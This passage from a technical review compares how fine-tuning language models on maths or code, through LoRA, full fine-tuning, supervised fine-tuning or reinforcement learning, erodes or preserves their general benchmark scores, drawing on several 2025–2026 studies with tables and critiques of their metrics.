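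LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning in preserving general scores was largest on code. At rank 256, LoRA reached 49.8% on HumanEval after four epochs, with a general score of 63.1%. Full fine-tuning took eight epochs to reach 49.7%, and its general score was then 44.6%, which is 18.5 points lower. Low ranks did not have this advantage because they learned less. Rank 16 had reached only 35.8% on HumanEval after four epochs.

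LoRA had no such advantage in maths. Full fine-tuning reached 64.1% on GSM8K in two epochs, with a general score of 59.9%. LoRA at rank 64 reached 62.4% in four epochs, with a general score of 60.8%. The paper concludes that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code, and full fine-tuning for maths.

They also looked for the reason LoRA protects a model. Models trained with either of two standard restraints, weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) or attention dropout (which switches off random connections during training), forgot about as much as those given ordinary full fine-tuning, so a general restraint on training is not enough. They then measured how many independent directions made up the difference between the original and fully fine-tuned weights. For one matrix 4,096 numbers wide, it took more than 1,500 directions to account for 90% of the change, while the LoRA runs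 allowed at most 256. Full fine-tuning evidently makes many changes that LoRA cannot. The analysis covers only continued pretraining on code, and it does not show that the extra directions cause the forgetting.

The continued pretraining runs give the fairest comparison of maths and code, since the full fine-tuning runs on each used the same learning rate and batch size. The general score was 54.5% after 20 billion tokens of Python code and 61.8% after 20 billion tokens of OpenWebMath. Biderman and colleagues point out that OpenWebMath consists mostly of English sentences; language-detection tools classed 99.7% of a large sample as English. It differs much less than Python does from the text the model first trained on.

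In the same runs, the amount of text mattered little by itself. One pass over MetaMathQA, about 0.1 billion tokens, left the model with a lower general score than 20 billion tokens of OpenWebMath did.

### Why the order reverses

Training length is the best-supported explanation, because Biderman and colleagues varied it directly. Zheng's runs lasted one epoch, and at that point Biderman's study did not find code more harmful than maths either. The two datasets did equal damage under full fine-tuning, and maths did slightly more under LoRA. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing Zheng's short runs with the long runs behind Biderman's headline result.

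Repeated training on the same maths data can also lower other scores after first raising them. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch, then fine-tuned them on 100,000 maths examples for between 1 and 32 epochs. Maths scores rose until about the eighth epoch, but scores on other reasoning tasks (code, logic, tables and common sense) peaked at two to four epochs and then fell. In a second experiment, they trained for one epoch on between 50,000 and 400,000 examples. Maths scores improved steadily with more examples, while the other scores fluctuated and sometimes fell. These models were very weak, with maths scores in the low teens after one epoch, so larger models may peak at different points.

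Unequal training settings may account for much of the remaining difference between maths and code. In Zheng's study, training on the maths data took 3.6 times as many weight updates as training on the code data. In Biderman's, the number of updates per epoch was similar, about 510 for maths and 570 for code, but the learning rates probably differed. In a search over learning rates, full fine-tuning worked best at 5 × 10⁻⁵ for code and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for maths, and the main maths runs used that maths value. If the code runs also used their best value, each code update was about five times as large as each maths update, because the LionW optimiser changes every weight in proportion to the learning rate.

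In each study, the dataset that did more damage probably moved the weights further. This could reconcile the two studies, but it does not fit all the results. Biderman's LoRA runs on code used twice the learning rate of those on maths, yet did less harm for four epochs. In the continued pretraining runs, code did more harm than maths at the same learning rate. Neither study fine-tuned on the two question-and-answer sets with the total size of the updates held equal, so this explanation remains untested.

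The starting models differ too. Zheng's instruction-tuned models had learned ways of answering that training on MetaMathQA, with its fixed closing phrase, could overwrite, while the base version of Llama-2-7B had few. None of the studies here trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on both datasets, which would test this explanation.

The studies disagree partly because they use different benchmarks. Most of the evidence that code helps comes from BBH, which Biderman's general score leaves out. Without BBH, code has almost no effect on Llama or Ministral at the lower learning rate, but maths still harms both, with Llama losing an average of 3.4 points over the other four tests. On HellaSwag, the only test common to both studies, Llama lost 1.4 points with code and 2.4 with maths, a much smaller difference than in the overall averages.

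Finally, the two studies scored answers differently. Zheng and colleagues used the default templates of the OpenCompass harness, which probably could not read many of the collapsed Llama model's replies. Biderman's group used likelihood scoring, so unreadable replies cannot explain their 41%, and long training on code must have changed the probabilities the model assigns to answers. Neither group scored its models both ways.

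### Maths data mixed with conversation

Both of those studies trained on maths or code alone, but developers of general-purpose models usually mix such data with ordinary conversations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this mix in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* They fine-tuned a control copy of the base model Mistral-7B on about 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset. They fine-tuned others on the same conversations plus an equal number of maths examples. One of these used MetaMathQA, and another used a NuminaMath set whose solutions include snippets of code.

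They say they added the conversations because models could no longer follow other instructions when fine-tuning ended with hundreds of thousands of maths examples. This is an independent report of a problem similar to the Llama collapse.

The general tests numbered eight:

- ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles
- LogiQA, which takes its questions from logic exams
- ProofWriter, which asks what follows from a list of written rules
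- GPQA, very hard science questions by specialists
- the science and engineering subjects of MMLU
- WinoGrande, ARC Challenge and BBH

The GSM8K score was 72.4% with MetaMathQA, compared with 40.7% in the control. The paper's printed results show that scores on six of the eight general tests fell a little with each maths dataset, while those on ZebraLogic and ProofWriter improved. The paper's text instead gives seven falls for MetaMathQA and eight for the NuminaMath set. With MetaMathQA, the largest fall was 2.9 points, on WinoGrande, and the average over all eight tests fell by 1.2 points. With the NuminaMath set, the average fell by about half a point. Many of these tests are much smaller than MMLU, so few of the individual falls would be convincing alone.

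This gained 32 points on GSM8K and lost about one point elsewhere, a far better trade-off than any in Zheng's tables. The conversations probably helped, but the models also started with different abilities. Mistral-7B was weak at word problems before fine-tuning, so it had a lot of room to improve.

Code data had a similar effect. When Zhou and colleagues mixed Magicoder-Evol-Instruct into the conversations, Mistral-7B improved clearly on ZebraLogic and few other tests. They chart these results but don't give the exact scores. The gain on ZebraLogic resembles Llama's gain on BBH, which also contains many logic puzzles and tasks that require tracking objects through a series of moves. Practice at programming might help with such puzzles, but two results on different tests are weak evidence.

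To test continued pretraining, the paper used models that other groups had released and gave each the same conversational fine-tuning. DeepSeekMath is a version of the code model DeepSeek-Coder trained further on a large body of mathematical text. It scored higher than DeepSeek-Coder on six of the eight tests, rising from 47.5% to 54.3% on the MMLU science subjects and from 40.1% to 46.1% on ARC Challenge. The paper's claim that continued pretraining on maths helps general reasoning depends mainly on this model.

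Rho-Math, another model in the same table, weakens the claim. It is Mistral-7B after continued pretraining on OpenWebMath, with a method that trains only on selected tokens. Its scores rose on four tests and fell on four, with losses of more than four points on GPQA, WinoGrande and ARC Challenge. Its average over the eight tests fell by 1.3 points, about as much as with MetaMathQA. DeepSeekMath may have gained because its parent, DeepSeek-Coder, was unusually weak outside code, scoring 40% on ARC Challenge against 54% for Mistral-7B. Mathematical web pages contain a good deal of ordinary English, which a code model may have lacked.

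Qi and colleagues controlled the data more tightly and found both effects in the same family of models. They continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 50 billion tokens of mathematical web text. As the maths tokens increased, its average score fell gradually on six tests of common sense and school science, in which the model compares the probabilities of given answers. Some versions also saw general text and were then fine-tuned on maths. Their written answers to non-maths reasoning tasks improved with more maths pretraining, up to about 32 billion tokens. WinoGrande belongs to the first group of tests, and all five maths-trained models in Zhou's table, including DeepSeekMath, scored below their controls on it. Maths pretraining can apparently strengthen step-by-step reasoning while weakening common-sense judgements, so a study's conclusion may depend on which kind of test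 it includes.

### Specialists that companies have released

Harmon and colleagues applied their question-by-question count to finished specialist models and their parents. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math by continuing to pretrain the Qwen2.5 base models on large amounts of code or maths. At 7 billion parameters, after the correction for lucky guesses, the code model lost 7.6% of answers and gained 6.2%, while the maths model lost 12.9% and gained 6.3%. The maths model's net loss was therefore about five points larger, which agrees with Zheng's tables but contradicts Biderman's summary.

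The difference is greatest in subjects that rely on stored knowledge. In the liberal arts, the maths model had a net loss of 18 points and the code model a net loss of 5. In science and technology, the net losses were 11 and 3 points. On logic questions, both models gained slightly more than they lost. The two models also differ in the amount of data and the training settings, which Alibaba chose for each, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of subject matter.

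The maths model also did worse than its parent on maths questions, where its losses exceeded its gains by about three points. It had trained on billions of tokens of mathematics, so it probably had not forgotten high-school algebra. Most of these questions came from MMLU, where the base models had to answer without working through the problem, and the maths model may have become worse at answering that way. This could also explain some of its losses in other subjects.

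Code models can also lose a great deal. OpenCodeReasoning, a pair of Nvidia models that the paper's tables call Nemotron Code Reasoning, were trained on long reasoning traces for programming problems, and long traces have their own effects. Compared with the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models they were built from, the 7-billion-parameter version lost 17.7% of answers and gained 6.7%, and the 14-billion version lost 14.9% and gained 5.8%. When Harmon and colleagues read individual replies, they found answers buried in Python code, as in Alibaba's code models.

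The maths model OpenMath2 had the worst result in this group, losing 28.8% of answers and gaining 4.2%. The paper lists it among models trained from an instruction-tuned parent. But the maximum possible losses printed beside its scores are identical to those for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the authors measured it against that model.

### Does narrow data cause the losses?

Zhou's and Harmon's groups both suggest that the breadth of the training data matters more than its subject. A plausible reason is that each training step changes weights the model uses for many purposes. If the data are varied, a change that spoils the model's ordinary English will also make some training examples less probable, so later steps will tend to undo it. Training only on short word problems with short solutions does not correct such changes.

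Zhou and colleagues support the idea with a plot. They took 1,000 questions from each benchmark and 10,000 from each of three training sets, and turned every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. They then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. OpenWebMath and WebInstruct (about 10 million science and maths questions from the web) covered much of the same area as the general reasoning tests. MetaMathQA formed a tighter cluster around the maths tests.

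The plot supports the claim that MetaMathQA covers fewer topics, but it is weak evidence that coverage determines the scores. A two-dimensional plot can hide most of the differences between embeddings, and Zhou's group judged the overlap by eye instead of measuring it in a way that could be compared with the change in score. The models trained on broader sets did not do consistently better, either. MAmmoTH2, which trained on WebInstruct, improved on four of the eight tests, fell on three and tied on one. Rho-Math, which trained on OpenWebMath, improved on four and fell on four. Zhou's group also uses OpenWebMath to explain DeepSeekMath's success, but says that DeepSeek trained that model on a different corpus.

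Harmon and colleagues compare OpenCodeReasoner with the OpenThinker models, which were trained on a wider mixture of reasoning problems. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter parent, OpenThinker lost 12.6% of answers and OpenCodeReasoner lost 17.7%. But a later model from the same project, OpenThinker3, lost only 8.4%, so the two broadly trained models differ almost as much as OpenThinker and the narrower OpenCodeReasoner do. Harmon and colleagues also say the main cause of OpenCodeReasoner's losses may be weaker instruction-following, which changes how the model presents its answers.

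Biderman and colleagues provide a better comparison. They also fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Tülu 2 mixture, about 326,000 examples of conversation, science, maths, code and other tasks. After two epochs, its general score was 66.0%, against 59.9% with MetaMathQA and 57.9% with the code set. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.5% to 32.4%, compared with 64.1% after training on MetaMathQA. The general score did not drop noticeably until six epochs, when it was 62.1%. The starting model and the general tests were the same in all three cases, but the learning rate for the Tülu 2 runs was half that of the maths runs, which may explain some of the difference in general scores.

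Other results suggest that breadth is not the full explanation. Zhou's group also tried OpenOrca, which covers maths, science, code and general knowledge, and found large gains on some tests and losses on others. Broad data may prevent damage without improving general scores. Breadth is even less able to explain why one pass over Magicoder-Evol-Instruct did almost no harm to Zheng's models, since that dataset is about as narrow in subject as MetaMathQA.

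The maths and code datasets may differ more in repetition than in subject. The 395,000 items in MetaMathQA come from fewer than 15,000 original problems, so the model sees each problem about 26 times per epoch, in slightly different forms. In that respect, one pass over MetaMathQA resembles many passes over a small dataset, and many passes caused the damage when Biderman's group trained on code. This would explain why one epoch of maths could hurt a model more than one epoch of code. None of these studies tested this directly by varying only the number of distinct problems while keeping the number of tokens and weight updates fixed.

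## Short solutions, long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning

A solution to a maths problem can be three lines long or run to thousands of tokens of trying, checking and starting again. Fine-tuning on MetaMathQA, which has short solutions, lowered general scores in several studies. Zhou and colleagues also tested models that had learned maths from long reasoning traces or through reinforcement learning (RL), and most improved outside maths as well.

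### Long traces from a few hundred problems

LIMO and s1.1 are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. LIMO was trained on 817 maths problems with long traces, and s1.1 on 1,000 problems, mostly maths with some exam questions on English, law and logic. As a control, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the s1.1 solutions to about 419 tokens on average, and the model trained on these is s1.1-short. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average reply length in tokens in brackets. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA, and CRUXEval tests whether a model can predict what a short Python function returns or find an input that produces a given result.

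| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1-short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 65.4 (414) | 73.1 (2,303) | 73.9 (3,854) | 59.6 (208) |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0 (443) | 55.1 (3,990) | 60.6 (4,318) | 53.5 (312) |
| ZebraLogic | 26.4 (683) | 44.5 (2,710) | 37.0 (2,971) | 21.1 (529) |
| ARC Challenge | 93.3 (254) | 95.9 (892) | 95.4 (1,856) | 80.6 (172) |
| CRUXEval | 69.3 (167) | 77.5 (2,390) | 65.9 (2,359) | 52.1 (307) |
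| HumanEval | 87.2 (173) | 88.4 (228) | 87.8 (295) | 85.4 (226) |
| Average | 65.3 | 72.4 | 70.1 | 58.7 |

LIMO beat its parent model on all six tests, although this training used only maths. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a habit of longer reasoning that carries over to other subjects. In a LogiQA question they reproduce, LIMO rechecks its intermediate steps, tries more than one line of argument and corrects a mistake, while the parent follows a single line and answers incorrectly. The reply lengths support this explanation. On HumanEval, where LIMO's replies barely grew, its score rose by only 1.2 points, or about two problems out of 164.

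Shortening the solutions made s1.1-short score lower than s1.1 on every test. It also scored lower than the parent on every test except GPQA Diamond, where it was 3.5 points ahead. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the margin of error for comparing two scores is about 10 points. That lead is probably noise, and LIMO's 5.1-point gain on the same test may be too.

The control used the same problems as s1.1, so the form of the solutions must matter. Length is probably only part of the reason. The parent also writes short replies on ARC Challenge, but it scores 93.3% while s1.1-short scores 80.6%. On CRUXEval, s1.1-short wrote longer replies than the parent but scored 17 points lower; s1.1 wrote replies 14 times as long as the parent's and still scored 3.4 points lower than the parent. GPT-4o's rewriting may have introduced errors or an answering style that suited the model badly.

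Long traces can also hurt performance on tests that require a short or precisely formatted reply. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the same two models on IFEval, a set of over 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The parent scored 79.1%, LIMO 75.9% and s1.1 only 52.8%. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content in a text, the scores were 77.5%, 71.2% and 50.8%, in the same order.

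Harmon and colleagues found little forgetting and little improvement in models from the s1.1 and LIMO families. Their study used multiple-choice questions and let the models write up to about 32,000 tokens, so long traces didn't lower the scores. Because the models were trained on so few examples, they plausibly kept nearly all their knowledge and changed mainly in how they answered.

### Reinforcement learning on a maths model

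Zhou and colleagues also tested models from SimpleRL, a project that trains models on maths problems with RL. It rewards models for correct final answers and penalises them if the answer isn't in a LaTeX box. SimpleRL started from two Alibaba models, the maths specialist Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. One version of the maths model had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before the RL. Scores are in per cent.

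| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LogiQA | ARC Challenge | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 91.4 | 53.5 | 44.4 | 26.6 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| After RL | 90.6 | 81.5 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| After SFT, then RL | 91.7 | 85.1 | 65.2 | 45.3 | 79.7 | 50.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 62.9 | 61.8 | 39.4 | 40.9 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| After RL | 91.9 | 78.7 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 79.5 | 79.8 |

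RL on maths raised the maths specialist's score by 8.7 points on LogiQA and 11.2 on ARC Challenge. But the specialist started far behind the general model on both, and its 26.6% on LogiQA was about chance for four options. Even after SFT and RL, it only matched the general model on ARC Challenge. The general model gained almost nothing from RL on LogiQA, ARC Challenge or HumanEval. So the specialist may have regained abilities it already had but could not show, in which case RL taught it less new reasoning than the gains suggest.

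Rewarding boxed answers could explain part of this, because it trains the model to finish with an answer that a program can find. The model's MATH score rose by 28 points, a large gain given that it already solved 91% of GSM8K. Its replies on MATH shrank from 1,291 tokens to 535, while those on LogiQA nearly doubled in length. Base models often ramble after answering, so the length of their replies is a poor measure of how much they reason.

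Zhou and colleagues suggest that the SFT stage gave RL a more stable starting point. They didn't compare against a model trained with SFT only, so SFT alone might account for most of the extra gain. The model trained with SFT and then RL also lost 13.4 points on HumanEval, more than the margin of error of about 11 points.

The GPQA results depend heavily on who ran the test. Zhou and colleagues report that the general 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.4% to 51.0% after RL. Huan and colleagues report a fall from 37.5% to 29.3% for a SimpleRL model trained from the same parent, which may be the same model Zhou and colleagues tested.

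### The same maths questions, two training methods

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about training methods, so Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, they used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B-Instruct, and kept only those with the right final answer. One copy learned from solutions written in the larger model's thinking mode, which produces long traces, and another from solutions written with thinking switched off.

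Huan and colleagues trained the RL copy without showing it any solutions. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of RL that favours answers with a higher reward than their group's average. Each group was 16 answers to the same problem. Only a correct final answer earned a reward. Training took about one and a half passes over the problems with both methods.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on their three groups of tests, with averages recalculated from the individual scores.

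| Test | Base model | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths contest) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Maths average** | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
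| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Other reasoning average** | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| **Non-reasoning average** | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

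RL on maths alone raised all twelve scores. The SFT copies improved on some reasoning tests, but their averages on the non-reasoning tests fell by 25 and 17 points. The paper reports RL's average on the other reasoning tests as 60.0, but this must be an error, because the four scores average 51.0 and the same table lists RL's lead over SFT as about 5 points. It also reports the non-thinking SFT copy's average as 45.2 instead of 44.1.

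Some of the base model's scores are too low to be believable measures of its ability. It solves 60% of MATH500, so it should score more than 10% on CoQA, whose passages contain the answers. The version of ACPBench that Huan and colleagues used is multiple choice, and the base model's 10.7% is probably worse than guessing. All three fine-tuned copies scored between 65% and 69% on it, so nearly any training that taught the model to state an answer would probably have produced most of the gain. On the six non-maths tests other than CoQA and ACPBench, the base model averaged 47.1%, the RL copy 53.9%, and the SFT copies 32.6% and 36.3%. The RL copy still scores highest, but its gain over the base model is smaller without those two tests.

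The losses after SFT may also be less severe than they look. Huan and colleagues tested Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B with thinking on and off, changing only the prompt and not the weights. With thinking off, it scored 90.5% on IFEval, 70.7% on HaluEval and 44.1% on CoQA. With thinking on, it scored 42.9%, 5.5% and 2.6%, almost the same as the SFT copy trained on thinking traces. A model can evidently score close to zero on HaluEval in this harness without having lost the ability the test is meant to measure.

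One of their examples shows how this can happen. The prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The RL copy does so and then writes the email. The SFT copy begins by discussing the task, which already breaks the instruction, and then repeats itself for thousands of tokens.

Long traces are not the only cause of the losses. On MC-TACO, turning thinking on lowered the score of Alibaba's model only from 74.9% to 66.1%, while the SFT copy scored 38.2%. The copy trained on non-thinking solutions also did badly on IFEval and HaluEval.

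Neither MMLU nor BoolQ is among the twelve tests. HeadQA is the closest to MMLU because it uses multiple-choice exam questions that depend on stored knowledge. Scores on HeadQA changed little, falling by just under three points after SFT and rising by just under three after RL.

### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise such results in one number. For each benchmark they compute the relative gain, (score after − score before) / score before, and average it over a group of benchmarks to get ΔR. The index for a group is then

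TI = 100 × ΔR(group) / ΔR(maths)

A value above zero means that the group improved along with maths. The index is meant to show how much of the improvement in maths carries over, but its highest value in this experiment, +741.5, is for the non-thinking SFT copy on the other reasoning tests, even though RL did better on those tests.

Nearly all of that value comes from ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 5.48. The relative gains on the other three tests were 0.14 (GPQA), −0.21 (LiveCodeBench) and −0.07 (HeadQA), which makes the average 1.34. The index is so large because that average is divided by the average relative gain in maths, which was only 0.18 because this copy had learned little maths. Without ACPBench the index is about −25.

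The SFT copy that learned from thinking traces had almost the same gain on the other reasoning tests, 1.35, but its maths gain was 1.57, so its index is only 86. A model that learns less maths can therefore have a higher index. The paper prints this index as +68.6, which is also the model's ACPBench score and may be a copying error. It prints +79.6 for RL, but the scores give 84.

The index for RL also depends heavily on single benchmarks. It falls from 84 to 15 on the reasoning tests without ACPBench, and from +29.3 to about +5 on the non-reasoning tests without CoQA. The formula also doesn't work when a base model scores zero, as Llama 3.1 8B did on both AIME contests, yet the paper gives an index for a model trained from it.

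Huan and colleagues also computed the index for released models and found that those trained with RL mostly had higher values than those trained with SFT. But in their main comparison, seven of the nine SFT models started from an instruction-tuned model, while all five RL models started from a base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 80.0% on IFEval and its base version 47.4%, so the score of a model built from the instruction-tuned version can fall much further. RL also sometimes lowered general benchmark scores. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained on maths with RL, fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval.

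### Why RL might disturb a model less

A model may have to change a great deal to reproduce someone else's text, as SFT requires, while in RL it learns from text that it already writes. Huan and colleagues measured the effect with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one, then for a prompt *x*

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(*y* | *x*) log [π₀(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*)]

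with the sum running over every possible output *y*. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the original model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%. If fine-tuning changes this to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.04. If it changes to 50% and 50%, the divergence is 0.37.

On IFEval prompts, the RL copy diverged from the base model by 0.019 and the non-thinking SFT copy by 0.283. Both were trained only on maths, so SFT changed how the model responds to ordinary requests far more than RL did. On MATH500, the divergence was 0.084 for the RL copy and 0.372 for the SFT copy.

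Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this divergence predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and measured how much performance it lost on six tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and IFEval. DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote the maths solutions for SFT. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded only correct answers. They trained dozens of models with different learning rates and batch sizes, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on the old ones.

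As models improved on the new task, their performance on the old tests stayed almost unchanged with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply for maths, where even small gains came with large losses. Comparing the best of many runs is fairer than comparing one run of each method, because a single unlucky learning rate is less likely to decide the result. However, the main chart combines the old tests into one score, so the effect on MMLU alone is unclear. The maths comparison also mixes the effect of the training method with that of reasoning style, since the SFT models learned R1's long traces while the RL models kept closer to their own way of writing.

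The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of training method. They worked mainly with a small image classifier, because they could train it hundreds of times. They first trained it to sort clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone and checked how much it forgot about clothes. A curve based on KL divergence, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71%.

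Two more experiments suggest that the content of the training data matters more than the training algorithm. In the first, the classifier forgot even less with SFT than with RL when the SFT labels were the correct ones closest to its existing answers. In the second, a model trained with SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched the trade-off that RL had reached.

A simple example shows why RL tends to find these nearby solutions. Suppose a model solves an equation by algebra 40% of the time, solves it by trial and error 10% of the time, and gives a wrong answer from memory the other 50%. If RL training runs to its ideal end, it removes the wrong answers, and the model uses algebra 80% of the time and trial and error 20%, the same four-to-one ratio as before. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always give a correct answer, this one has the smallest KL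 divergence from the original. SFT would instead push the model towards a teacher's solutions, even ones the model would almost never have written. The proof uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, so it supports the explanation but does not fully establish it.

RL also differs from SFT in pushing the model away from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of training on the model's own current outputs (on-policy training), Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. A version of RL that ignored wrong answers behaved like ordinary RL. A method that used both right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like SFT. The protection therefore came from on-policy training.

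Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained models on tasks including Countdown, a number puzzle, and tested the Countdown models on MMLU and other benchmarks. Models trained with RL learned their tasks without a noticeable drop elsewhere. SFT caused clear losses, whether the correct answers came from a larger model or from the model itself before training. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass over the data removed much of the loss, so a model's own outputs seem to protect it only if they are recent.

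Chen and colleagues also found a setting in which RL does slightly worse than SFT. In a simulation, they replaced the language model with one bell curve, which covered the old knowledge and had to move to cover a new task as well. RL lost 0.70 of the old area and SFT lost 0.64. With two bell curves, one for the old knowledge and one for the new task, RL left the old curve almost intact and SFT lost 0.12 of it. They argue that real language models resemble the second case, which is plausible, but the simulation can't test it.

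### Evidence that RL forgets too

Harmon and colleagues concluded that SFT and RL on reasoning traces lead to similar amounts of forgetting, so they did not report the two separately. But they had no matched pairs of models, and few of their models had been trained with RL. One of these, INTELLECT-2, had barely changed. Another, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, forgot a good deal in every subject group. They read its replies and found that it often did not follow the required format and sometimes wrote random text in several languages. This shows that RL does not guarantee retention, but the controlled experiments are better evidence about the average difference between the methods.

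The strongest challenge comes from a repeat of the Huan experiment on a second model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same maths data to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. RL improved both models at maths, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on every task outside maths. It raised Qwen's scores on some knowledge and planning tests, and on GPQA Diamond the SFT version of Qwen scored higher than either RL version.

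Cheng and colleagues explain this by proposing that RL strengthens every reasoning strategy that solves the training problems and suppresses the rest, and that these preferences spread to other questions that the model treats as similar. In the equation example, RL teaches the model to stop answering from memory, which helps with equations, but a history question may need recall. SFT narrows the range further because it strengthens only the strategies that the teacher used. The Qwen copies learned from a larger Qwen model, which probably shares many of their strategies, and this may be why Gemma lost more.

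They checked part of the theory by classifying the strategies in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a strategy that the base model had not used in its 16 attempts at that question. RL may have added new strategies, or it may have made rare ones common enough to show up.

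The comparison is confounded because Qwen started as a base model and Gemma as an instruction-tuned one. Some of Qwen's apparent transfer from maths, in both this study and Huan's, may come from learning to finish with a clear answer, which Gemma already did. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model would help test this.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a counterexample to the link between KL divergence and forgetting. An RL model retained more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's by KL divergence. SFT and RL did similar damage to earlier abilities when the models had adapted only a little to the new task, but SFT did more damage as they adapted further. If the KL result holds more widely, a small divergence can't be the only reason RL preserves earlier abilities.

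During RL, a model can also lose abilities it gained earlier in the same training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual maths and coding problems while models with 3 to 8 billion parameters train on those subjects. The models learned to solve some problems and later could no longer solve them. Replaying earlier material during training reduced these losses. A rising average score in the training subject can therefore hide losses within it, just as an average MMLU score can.

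The clearest direct comparison of SFT and RL on MMLU comes from training on another kind of task. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains models to predict what will happen next in simulated household tasks and customer-service conversations. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, one model fell by 10.1 points after SFT and 2.4 after RL. A second model, which started 10 points higher, fell by 0.7 after SFT and 0.3 after RL. As with maths, SFT lowered scores more than RL, but the second model lost so little with either method that the choice hardly mattered.

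*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which is about SFT on rewritten maths solutions, removes the maths subjects from MMLU, MMLU-Pro and a third exam benchmark before measuring forgetting, so that gains in maths don't hide losses elsewhere. The same test would suit the RL models, since they have the largest gains in maths.

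## Learning rate, frozen layers and mixed-in general data

Different training settings can produce almost the same gain in skill with very different losses elsewhere. In Zheng's Llama runs, for example, the collapse mostly disappeared at a quarter of the learning rate, and the maths score improved too. Developers can also freeze part of the model, mix general text into the training data, or use the original model to check the fine-tuned model's answers. Each of these methods reduces the gain in new skill, takes more computing time, or both.

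### Large steps and small steps

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two passes over data on using software tools. The paper compared two settings that differ only in learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Before | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch 64 | Rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batch 16 |
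|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (the new skill) | 41.2 | 67.4 | 66.3 |
| IFEval | 73.3 | 40.1 | 69.9 |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.9 | 36.1 | 45.7 |
| HellaSwag | 62.0 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| MMLU | 71.8 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
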